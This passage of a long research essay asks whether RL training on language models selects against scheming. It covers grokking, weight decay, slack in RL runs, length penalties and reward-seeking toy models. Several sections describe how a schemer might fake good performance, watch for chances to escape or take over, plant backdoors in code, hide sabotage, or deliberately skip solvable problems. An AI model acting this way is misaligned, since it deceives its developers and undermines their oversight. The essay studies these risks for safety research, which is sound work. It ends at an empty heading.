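A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with a smaller norm. If the memorizing circuit needs 1.5 times the norm of the general one, its weight decay penalty, which is proportional to the squared norm, is 2.25 times as large. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one, while accuracy on the training data stays at 100%.

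The delay arises because the network learns the general circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this by simulating two circuits with fixed answers and letting training adjust their strengths. When the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, test performance improved late. When both circuits were equally quick to learn, test performance improved from the start. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

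Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset. The memorizing circuit has to store each new example, whereas the general circuit can handle it unchanged. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. As the dataset grew, those networks needed a larger norm to reach the same confidence, but networks that had learned the general solution did not. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and training should favour memorization below it.

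This led to a prediction that a network could lose its general solution. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned addition modulo 113 perfectly and kept training them on only some of the same examples. Below a sharp threshold in dataset size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, which they called ungrokking. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing μ scales the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion.

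Near the critical size, the two circuits can also both contribute to the answers. In 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six ended at middling test accuracy. One example levelled off at 83%. Many other runs stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

If we treat training accuracy as the reward, weight decay is an extra criterion that decides between solutions with equal accuracy. Ungrokking shows that it doesn't always lead to the solution a developer would want. Weight decay favours small parameters, which produces the general solution when there is enough data but memorization when there is too little.

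### What later work has confirmed and revised

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run didn't use any. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can happen without it, though more slowly, and suspect that gradient descent has other biases with a similar effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which delayed generalization can still occur without weight decay. In that model, regularization can change the length of the delay or prevent the network from reaching a given test accuracy.

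A general solution may also fail to last without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay for about ten million steps stopped generalizing, even though the training data hadn't changed. The theory of circuit efficiency doesn't predict this collapse, because it assumes weight decay.

Researchers now understand much better when weight decay takes effect. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with very weak weight decay has two phases. Training first follows the path it would have taken without weight decay, until it reaches a connected set of solutions where the loss is at a local minimum. After a time of about 1/μ, where μ is the strength of the weight decay, it starts to drift along that set toward smaller parameters. The proof doesn't show that smaller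 parameters generalize better, and it excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a delay proportional to 1/(ημ) for linear models, where η is the learning rate, and finds the same scaling in networks learning modular addition.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the size of the parameters, measured by their norm, causes the delay or only changes alongside it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this on modular addition in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. In ordinary training, their networks generalized when the norm had fallen to nearly the same value each time. When the researchers instead held the norm at various multiples of that value throughout training, the networks still generalized, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm, and a norm 10% higher roughly doubled it. A network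 that seems unable to generalize may therefore just need a longer run.

That rule may not apply to language models. Truong and colleagues found that it changed when they added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Language models generally use some form of normalization. Truong and colleagues also cite studies in which networks grokked while their norms increased. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that regularization and optimization matter more for grokking than the network's architecture.

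### How slowly training can break a tie

Even when gradient descent has a definite preference among perfect solutions, it may act on that preference very slowly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study data that a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can divide into two classes without error. Many lines usually do this. With a standard classification loss and no weight decay, gradient descent eventually finds the line with the widest margin, which is the one farthest from the nearest data point. After t steps, the parameters are

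$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + r(t)$$

The vector ŵ describes the widest-margin line. For almost all datasets, the remainder r(t) stays bounded while the first term keeps growing, so the first term eventually determines the direction of the line.

The logarithm appears because the loss on a correctly classified point falls roughly as e^(−w), where w is now the size of the parameters. The gradient shrinks at the same rate, so dw/dt = e^(−w), which gives w ≈ log t for large t. The points nearest the line have the largest remaining loss, so they dominate the later updates, which move the line away from them.

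After t training steps, the shortfall from the widest margin shrinks only as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. The shortfall at step 1,000 takes until about step 1,000,000 to halve, and the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 over the same period. Soudry and colleagues also trained an ordinary image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Its training error was down to 0.07% by epoch 400, and its validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9% over the remaining 3,600.

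The preference also depends on the optimizer. In one of their examples, Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, reached zero training error but didn't converge to the widest margin. Developers usually train language models with a variant of Adam.

Gradient noise can also break ties. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analyse SGD with a small learning rate after it has reached a connected set of solutions with minimal loss. Their main example uses label noise, random errors in the training labels that keep the updates noisy. The parameters x then drift along the set at a rate

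$$\frac{dx}{dk} \propto -\eta^2\,\nabla_T\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\nabla^2 L(x)\right]$$

Here k counts steps, and ∇_T is the slope along the set of solutions. The trace tr[∇²L] is the sum of the loss's curvature in all directions, so it is larger where the loss rises more sharply around a solution. The equation means that SGD moves slowly toward solutions where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less.

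Training at this stage is like moving through a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper at one end. Noise repeatedly pushes the parameters slightly up the walls. The gradient pushes them back down, and also slightly toward the end with gentler walls. This sideways push is proportional to the squared distance up the wall, which on average is proportional to the learning rate η. Each step multiplies the push by η again, so the parameters drift at a speed proportional to η².

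SGD with learning rate η therefore needs on the order of 1/η steps to reach the floor and 1/η² steps to move a noticeable distance along it. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is roughly a thousand steps compared with a million, though the theory gives only the scaling and not exact step counts.

### Long RL runs on language models

Much of this doesn't carry over directly to RL with right-or-wrong rewards. In supervised training, greater confidence in a right answer keeps lowering the loss, but in RL a right answer earns the same reward however confident the model was. Once every attempt at a prompt succeeds, GRPO gets no gradient from that prompt, so training on it doesn't widen a margin or add the noise that causes drift.

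Weight decay still acts, but probably too slowly to matter. Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 in most of their experiments, which makes 1/(ημ) equal to 1,000 steps. With ordinary settings for RL on language models, such as a learning rate of one millionth and a weight decay of 0.1, 1/(ημ) is 10 million steps. Over a run of 2,000 steps, weight decay would then shrink the parameters by only 0.02%.

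Measurements of trained models are consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms. Training had changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters and left the rest effectively unchanged. Weight decay normally applies to most of a model's parameters, so it can't have moved these models far.

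A model can keep improving on other problems after its reward has almost stopped rising. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran RL on a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a single math problem. The model was getting the problem right almost every time before step 100, but its average score on six math tests rose another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

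The researchers repeated the wind-pressure experiment with different parts of the training objective. The table gives each version's best score on a test of 500 math problems. The starting model scored 36.0%.

| Parts of the objective | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.8% |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 74.8% |
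| Weight decay and KL penalty, no reward | 39.0% |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% |

The entropy bonus favours more spread-out output probabilities. Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from reward and so differs from grokking, which depends strongly on regularization such as weight decay. Their conclusion is convincing for the improvement as a whole, but much of that improvement happened before the training score levelled off. Without the entropy bonus, they saw little improvement after about step 150, so the bonus seems to account for most of the later gain.

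Reward may still have contributed after the score levelled off. Each step used 128 groups of eight attempts at the problem. If the model succeeded 99% of the time, about ten groups per step would still contain a wrong answer and produce an update, so the model can keep receiving small corrections while the training curve looks perfect.

The model's reasoning on the training problem also changed. By step 1,860, its output mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. The grader checked only the final answer, so this text did not lower the reward. On test problems, the model still wrote normal reasoning and scored 74%. Two versions of a model with nearly perfect training scores can thus write very different reasoning, and here a developer could see the difference only by reading the outputs.

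A KL penalty can also undo a lead that one of two tied policies gained earlier in the run. Once failures are rare, reward has little influence on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and the penalty gradually returns that ratio to its starting value.

### Plateaus with unsolved tasks

Most RL runs use many prompts, and some of those prompts are still unsolved when the average reward levels off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, distinguishes two kinds of plateau. In a collapse, the attempts at each prompt all start getting the same reward early in training, and the training signal disappears. In saturation, the rewards still vary between attempts, but the average has reached a ceiling. The guide advises developers to stop at saturation because further training mostly wastes money. If they continue, the updates may keep changing the model even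 if its score stays the same.

The set of solved prompts also changes during a run. In an experiment in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), another 443 prompts had joined the set by step 80, while the score on a competition math test rose from 22% to 33%. The method also trained on the solved prompts by adding constructed wrong answers, so the unsolved prompts may not account for the whole gain.

Updates from unsolved prompts can affect behaviour on solved ones, much as rejected answers to some questions affected the answers to others in Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication network. For example, two motives could earn equal reward on every solved task while only one of them helps with the harder tasks that remain. Reward on the harder tasks then determines which motive training favours.

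Many published runs end before reward has levelled off. *PRISM* (2026) reports that many math and coding scores were still rising late in training, in several models after hundreds of RL steps. Training reward can also be a poor guide to test performance. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on 1,209 problems, it was still improving on them after 2,000 steps but showed no significant gain on tests after step 1,000. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

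*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how many directions the vectors a model uses to represent text effectively spread across. RL with verifiable rewards concentrated them in fewer directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning spread them out. RL also made the models' outputs less varied, so the compression may reflect a model settling on fewer kinds of answer. It isn't evidence that RL chose the simpler of two equally rewarded motives.

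### What a longer run changes

A longer run lets training select between policies whose rewards are closer together. In the softmax model, a run twice as long can act on reward gaps about half as large. A longer run also gives criteria besides reward more time to separate policies that earn exactly the same reward. When rewards are nearly tied, these two effects can oppose each other, as when weight decay favours a policy that earns slightly less reward.

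In RL on language models, the evidence for the first effect is much stronger. The second effect is easiest to see when the tied policies produce different outputs, because their entropy and KL terms can then differ. Motives that produce the same text can differ only in the parameters. There, weight decay looks thousands of times too slow to matter in a typical run, and noise fades as prompts become solved. Extra training may therefore leave such a tie mostly unchanged once reward has levelled off, unless updates from unsolved tasks happen to favour one motive.

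## Speed: when extra reasoning costs reward

Two models can give the same answer after different amounts of thinking. A schemer has to work out that doing the task serves its distant goal, whereas a model whose goal is to do the task can start straight away. If the extra thinking lowers reward, training will tend to remove schemers. But the reduction may be tiny, and under some grading rules it is zero.

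### What a schemer has to think about

Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that performing well in training will protect its goal or bring it power later. It has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it also undermines its developers early on, for instance by putting backdoors into code, it has to plan the sabotage and cover it up. But a schemer can skip early sabotage and behave just like a reward-seeker until a good opportunity arrives.

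The people most worried about schemers tend to expect them to need little extra reasoning. Carlsmith finds that plausible for the decision to perform well, but less so for checking whether it's time to defect. He compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state, where the police constantly set traps and control much of what people can read. That person would have to think a lot before deciding that today is really the day to start. A schemer that checks too often neglects its task and loses reward, but if it waits too long, it gives its developers time to improve their defences and may even help them do it.

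Deception in general also takes effort. A lying witness has to invent details and keep them consistent, which is more work than remembering what happened. How much more depends on who is being fooled, since an adult can easily bluff a group of children.

### Ten steps in ten thousand

Carlsmith tries to quantify this for a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can do fewer than 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input. If deciding to perform well takes at least ten steps, and the model doesn't start on the task until it has finished them, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone toward earning reward.

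The schemer's extra computation has to be weighed against the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. He thinks it would be strange if saving that fraction of the parameters outweighed losing 0.1% of the computation. The comparison leaves out the computation spent checking for chances to escape, and in other rough calculations he puts the saving at only about 100 parameters.

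Computation and parameters can be compared by how much each affects a model's success rate. Suppose, as an invented figure, that doubling either one raises that rate by ten percentage points. Losing 0.1% of the computation then lowers it by about 0.014 points, and saving 0.0001% of the parameters raises it by about 0.000014 points. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, chance still moves the measured success rate by 0.014 points after nearly 8 million attempts, more than the 5.3 million DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in its whole training run.

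Carlsmith also concludes that both effects could easily be too small to distinguish from noise, especially when slack is high. The size of the scratchpad a developer gives the model, or when training stops, could matter more. He adds that this doesn't settle how likely schemers are, and leaves people with whatever they believed before they heard the two arguments.

He calls the estimate initial and hazy, and it depends on the architecture. A model might do its scheming in parallel with work on the task, or process its own outputs repeatedly to get many more steps. It might also store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it every time. Storing it takes up memory or parameters, so scheming would make the model more complex instead of slower. SGD might then keep the stored conclusion, which produces good behaviour, and discard the goal that led to it. The result of the check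 for escape opportunities is harder to store, because it changes with the situation.

A related argument is about skill more than speed. Carlsmith imagines two people stacking bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for money to make paperclips. The first probably develops better habits and a better eye for bricks. Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument, but *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly suggests that speed might favour a collection of narrow habits over both reward-seeking and scheming. Schemers and reward-seekers could still use such habits for routine work, which would remove much of the difference.

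### Whether speed counts apart from reward

Carlsmith thinks speed contributes to reward. But some RL algorithms also favour shorter reasoning when the reward is the same, which makes speed a criterion in addition to reward.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analyse proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in an answer. When the answer ends, the difference R between the actual and the predicted reward passes back to the earlier tokens, shrinking by a factor d at each token. With the common setting d = 0.95, the credit adds up to R/(1−d), or 20R, for any long answer. PPO then averages over the answer's T tokens, which gives

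$$\text{average credit per token} \approx \frac{R}{T(1-d)}$$

Although the grading doesn't depend on length, a right answer of 500 tokens gets 0.04R per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.02R. PPO therefore reinforces short right answers more strongly than long ones. Wrong answers have a negative R, so dividing by length punishes long wrong answers less strongly than short ones.

The derivation infers what PPO favours from the value of its loss rather than from its updates, so the experiments are better evidence. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, its answers grew longer. They then trained two models on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. The average answer on four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens in the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 in the larger one. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points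 on the three math tests and rose on science questions. The grader gave its lowest score to attempts without a final answer, so penalties for attempts cut off at the length limit may also have pushed the models toward shorter answers.

Fatemi and colleagues point out that the analysis doesn't cover GRPO. But the original GRPO also averages each answer's update over that answer's own length, whereas DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Under the original version, if a right answer is 1% longer, each of its tokens is reinforced about 1% less. So whether speed is an extra criterion can depend on a denominator that the developer chose for other reasons.

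### Favouring fast programs on purpose

If schemers are slower, developers could try to make slowness lower a model's reward by more. Carlsmith mentions putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in text people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to recognize.

A developer can favour faster models by capping the computation a model can use on any one task, or by penalizing all the computation it uses. With a cap, the developer could start very low and raise the limit slowly until the model performs well. But a cap that allows enough computation for the hardest task leaves plenty to spare on easy ones, and a schemer can use the spare computation to scheme. A penalty on all computation avoids this problem. For example, a developer can attach extra output layers partway through a network and reward it for answering early. Too high a penalty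 would favour memorized answers, which are fast but fail on new inputs.

Carlsmith warns that such measures must not make models much less capable, and some of them come close to using weaker models. If scheming's disadvantage in speed is much larger than its advantage in simplicity, though, a mild penalty on extra reasoning might be enough.

According to Carlsmith, Hubinger is pessimistic because larger networks do more computation on each input, which lets a simple algorithm run for longer, so the trend toward larger models favours simplicity over speed. Choosing the smallest network that fits the training data would favour speed, but in experiments on double descent, networks of about that size generalize worst. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that current language models don't fit their training data, so that result may not apply to them.

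### What written reasoning costs

Carlsmith's estimate is for a network that must answer within a fixed number of steps. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and can write more when they need more steps. As Geodesic notes, reward usually doesn't depend on a model's internal computation or its written reasoning. If only the final answer counts, a schemer can use a few hundred tokens on its plans, then do the task as well as any other model and get the same reward.

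The extra tokens cost something only if the grading rule makes them. In the standard length penalty described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer of length L earns 1 − cL, where c is a small cost per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. The table shows how much average reward 100 extra tokens would cost a model that succeeds 80% of the time:

| Grading rule | Reward lost |
|---|---|
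| Only the final answer counts | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.00001 per token | 0.0008 |
| Limit of 16,000 tokens, with answer lengths spread evenly up to it | 0.005 |
| Limit of 16,000 tokens, with every answer under 8,000 | 0 |

A length limit doesn't reduce a model's reward when its answers are short. Many newer length penalties also allow some reasoning without reducing reward. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a penalty that starts only when an answer gets close to the maximum length and is weaker for correct answers to hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty up to the median length of the correct answers in the group, then puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least to the answer. If it identifies those steps correctly, the method would penalize reasoning about a takeover more than reasoning about the problem.

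Right-or-wrong grading doesn't measure length, but with a length penalty, even a reward loss of 0.0008 can affect training. In groups where every answer is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards makes a tiny penalty count as much as a larger one. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, 100 extra tokens lower an answer's advantage by 0.05 on average. A difference of that size would match the noise after only about 400 attempts.

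Even so, the penalty isn't specific to scheming. A model can reduce it by dropping any 100 tokens, including ones it used to check its work. The penalty also counts only written tokens, so it wouldn't affect the ten steps in Carlsmith's example, which would fit inside the network's processing of a single token.

### How answer length changes during training

RL without a length penalty can leave a lot of unnecessary reasoning in a model's answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the test where the model scored highest, plain GRPO raised the average answer from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Training that rescaled the rewards to discourage length reached 94.0% with 1,764 tokens. On the hardest test, however, plain GRPO shortened the average answer from 14,032 to 12,540 tokens and improved accuracy.

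Extra reasoning can survive training even when it makes answers worse. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. One model scored 24.7% on a competition math test with a penalty and answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty and with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. Longer reasoning made the model's most common answer correct on more problems, but individual attempts differed from that answer more often. These are test scores rather than training rewards, and for another model, the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized one. But if a training run can leave five points of accuracy uncorrected, a schemer's few extra tokens seem unlikely to affect the outcome much.

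The choice of reward can also drive length to either extreme. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that learned to skip nearly all its reasoning under plain GRPO, even without a length penalty. The paper's own rubric-based reward, without its length penalty, made answers grow until training became unstable. Including the penalty kept length steady.

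Length penalties shorten answers, but a strong one can remove useful reasoning. In *DLER* (2025), training with a plain token limit on a small dataset cut answer length by 55% but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Merging some of the changes from this training back into the original model recovered the accuracy and kept a 47% cut. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that predicts users' queries. A fixed length penalty eventually removed its reasoning altogether, and its predictions no longer reflected the input. Fatemi and colleagues also warn that a model may stop early to save tokens before it has solved the problem.

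At least one major developer, DeepSeek, uses a length penalty. It trained an experimental version of V3.2, called Speciale, with "a reduced length penalty during RL", according to its technical report, which Simon Willison quotes in his blog post *DeepSeek-V3.2*. DeepSeek (2025) describes Speciale as stronger on complex tasks but says it uses more tokens. A developer competing on hard problems therefore has a reason to weaken the length penalty, which would count against a schemer.

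Heavy RL doesn't necessarily remove reasoning about the training process either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to nearly any interaction with very long reasoning about the environment's real purpose.

### When thinking about reward pays for itself

A model that thinks about its grader may earn more reward, because it may notice that a test is wrong or that the grader requires a particular format. The speed argument leaves out this benefit by treating reasoning about training as wasted effort. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, 100 tokens of such thinking reduce the reward for a correct answer by 0.001. The thinking increases reward overall if it turns failure into success in more than about one attempt in a thousand.

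*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of when this leads training to produce a reward-seeker. Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. In a given training environment, the average reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,h$$

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s is the reward it earns when it does, and h is the reward it earns when it doesn't. The essay calls s the reward-seeking skill and h the local skill, because h comes from habits that may work only in that environment. The difference s − h is the skill gap. Training makes the model reason about reward more often when the gap is positive and less often when it is negative.

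Both skills improve with practice, and under the theoretical model's assumptions, either can eventually earn a perfect score. A skill's learnability is how quickly it improves. An AI that rarely reasons about reward gets little practice at it, so local habits usually have time to catch up. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a positive skill gap and local habits improve slowly. It can also win without an initial gap if the AI learns it very quickly.

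Training on many environments changes this because habits can transfer between them. If a model learns to reason about the grader in a coding task, it may start doing so in a math task too. Every environment therefore reinforces reasoning about the grader, while a habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there.

The softmax formula for two policies can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a model reasons about reward in 0.1% of attempts at first, and this earns 0.2 more reward than local habits until they catch up after 500 units of training time. In one environment, reasoning about reward would need about 2,500 units to reach half of the attempts, so local habits would catch up first. With five environments, if the tendency transfers completely between them, it grows five times as fast and reaches half just in time. If it starts at 0.01% of attempts, it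 needs about fifty environments.

*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 environments. The less often a model reasons about reward at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to prevail, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. In one set of simulations, each environment was a point in space, and skills transferred more easily between nearby points. More environments still favoured reward-seeking, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The simulations rescaled the distances between environments to make the results comparable, so only the slope of the line is meaningful, and the results don't predict how many environments a real run would need.

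*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a less mathematical version of the argument. In a new environment, a model has no ready-made habit but may know what would earn reward, so RL reinforces the general motive that lets it act on that knowledge. According to the essay, this might not happen, because developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, and one habit for each kind could then be enough.

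The toy model makes strong assumptions, which its author acknowledges. It divides attempts into two kinds, assumes that transfer between environments adds linearly, and trains on all environments at once. It also assumes that skill gained through local habits doesn't help the trained model when it reasons about reward. Dropping that last assumption would probably make reward-seeking more likely, because a reward-seeker could use everything the trained model had already learned about the task. The author thinks existing training runs are too complicated to test the toy model on, and proposes building small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence so far from a large model. It found that sensitivity to graders' preferences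 rose during an RL run of OpenAI's o3.

The model also leaves out any reward lost to extra reasoning, and a footnote explicitly sets length penalties aside. A commenter objected to this omission, but thought that including the loss could either favor or disfavor reward-seeking. If reward-seeking works well everywhere, learning one general skill is easier than learning a separate one for each environment, so reward-seeking should win however rare it is at the start. If it still relies on skills specific to each environment, the extra reasoning isn't worthwhile.

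A reward penalty per token would change the long-run result. Once both skills earn a perfect score, the only difference in reward is the 0.001 a model loses on every attempt by using 100 extra tokens to think about the grader. Training then favours the local habits again, though very slowly. If only 1% of attempts still rely on them, the softmax formula gives about 54,000 units before that share reaches half, more than a hundred times the 500 units the takeover took. A run that stops before then will produce a reward-seeker, even though a model without the extra reasoning would have earned slightly more.

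The toy model doesn't distinguish schemers from other reward-seekers, because both reason about how to get a high reward and benefit equally from understanding the grader. But a schemer also has to think about its distant goal and when to act on it, and that reasoning earns no reward during training.

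## How much slack frontier reinforcement learning leaves

In 2023, Carlsmith guessed that pretraining leaves less slack than RL fine-tuning. He called this a naive impression and gave no argument for it. But it fits the fact that pretraining gives feedback on every token, while RL usually gives only one reward per attempt.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that frontier RL yields roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. If a task takes more than a million tokens and the grader marks only success or failure, the model gets less than one bit of information per million tokens.

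Carlsmith also thought developers could probably control slack, for example by training longer and on more data. Since then they have lengthened RL enormously.

### How much computation goes into RL

When Carlsmith wrote, RL was usually a brief last stage that adjusted a chatbot to human ratings. By early 2025 it had grown but was still small next to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper also cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase between two versions of xAI's Grok.

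At least one developer has since used more computation for post-training, the stages that include RL, than for pretraining. The coding company Cursor reports this in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) for a model it released in February 2026, which it built by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model. For comparison, scaling up DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL 20 times would bring it to 75% of the computation used for pretraining.

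Data suppliers' work has also shifted toward RL. Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, told Kantrowitz that more than half of its training work involved RL (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). Six months earlier, the share was probably under a quarter.

The absolute amount of compute used for reasoning training varies widely. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 140,000 GPU-hours for its reasoning training, or roughly 10²³ operations. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than a thousandth of that. These totals can include supervised fine-tuning, because developers don't agree on what counts as reasoning training.

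For OpenAI, the evidence is indirect. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training and RL. OpenAI later published the prediction error of its base models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that this error differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but has fallen a lot since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that this pattern may be an artefact of the measurement.

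More RL also doesn't have to mean more training overall. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives an example, though it compares only the final training runs and leaves out experiments. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says there is little data on RL scaling. RL training is clearly growing, but the most precise ratios come from DeepSeek and Cursor, not the largest American developers.

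### How close a longer run gets to the best reward

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reward rises with computation. They fitted this curve to the success rate on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems:

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_C is the success rate after computation C, R₀ is the rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The longest training run used a model with 8 billion parameters, and a curve fitted to its first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

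Rearranging the formula gives the share of the total gain that is still missing, which is 1/(1 + (C/C_mid)^B):

| Computation | Gain still missing if B = 1 | Gain still missing if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 3 × C_mid | 25% | 10% |
| 10 × C_mid | 9% | 1% |
| 30 × C_mid | 3% | 0.1% |

Suppose RL can raise a model's success rate by at most 30 percentage points, and B is 2. At ten times C_mid, the model is within 0.3 points of that ceiling, which looks like very little slack.

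But the ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the network. RL systems often use one program to generate attempts and another to compute updates, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer to reduce this difference, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Without that change, a developer who saw the curve flatten at 0.52 might have concluded that the model was close to its best, even though the same network could have solved another nine problems in every hundred.

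By definition, the less precise recipe left at least 0.09 of slack. RL could still correct some behaviors that lower reward by less than that. For example, a model that deliberately skipped one solvable problem in fifty would earn less than an otherwise identical model that didn't, and RL could correct the skipping. A run can therefore end far below the best achievable reward and still respond to much smaller differences between two policies it tries. Predictions about motives mostly depend on those smaller differences.

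Some details of the training recipe also affect slack. Khatri and colleagues started from an algorithm without a KL penalty, in line with published reports on large training runs. Such runs therefore have no penalty that sets how much reward to give up for staying close to the starting model. Like DAPO, their final recipe, ScaleRL, discards groups of attempts that all earn the same reward. It also stops resampling prompts that the model already solves most of the time. This saves computation, but if two policies differ only on those prompts, training stops acting on the difference.

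They also compared GRPO's division by the standard deviation with two alternatives, one of which left the division out, and all three performed similarly. So magnifying small reward differences, as GRPO does, doesn't seem to matter much for the final score. It could still affect which of two nearly tied policies training produces, because both would score about the same.

Most runs stop well before the ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this part of the curve in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using small language models that learned chess. They pretrained the models on human games, then ran RL on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added roughly the same amount to the success rate. If that amount were ten percentage points, doubling the compute would add about three, and increasing it by 10% would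 add about 0.4.

The best split between the two stages shifted towards RL as the compute budget grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of computation in the most efficient runs rose from 5% to 32%. If the same holds for frontier models, RL's share will grow with their budgets. On hard chess puzzles, more RL brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

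More computation also doesn't guarantee more rewards to learn from. An attempt of a million tokens takes at least a hundred times as much computation as one of 10,000 tokens, so a developer who moves to such long tasks can use a hundred times the computation without grading any more attempts. Even when the number of attempts rises tenfold, chance errors in the average reward shrink only to about a third. The longest ScaleRL run had 7,400 steps. At the study's usual 768 attempts per step, that would be 5.7 million attempts, close to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million.

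### When the grader reads the reasoning

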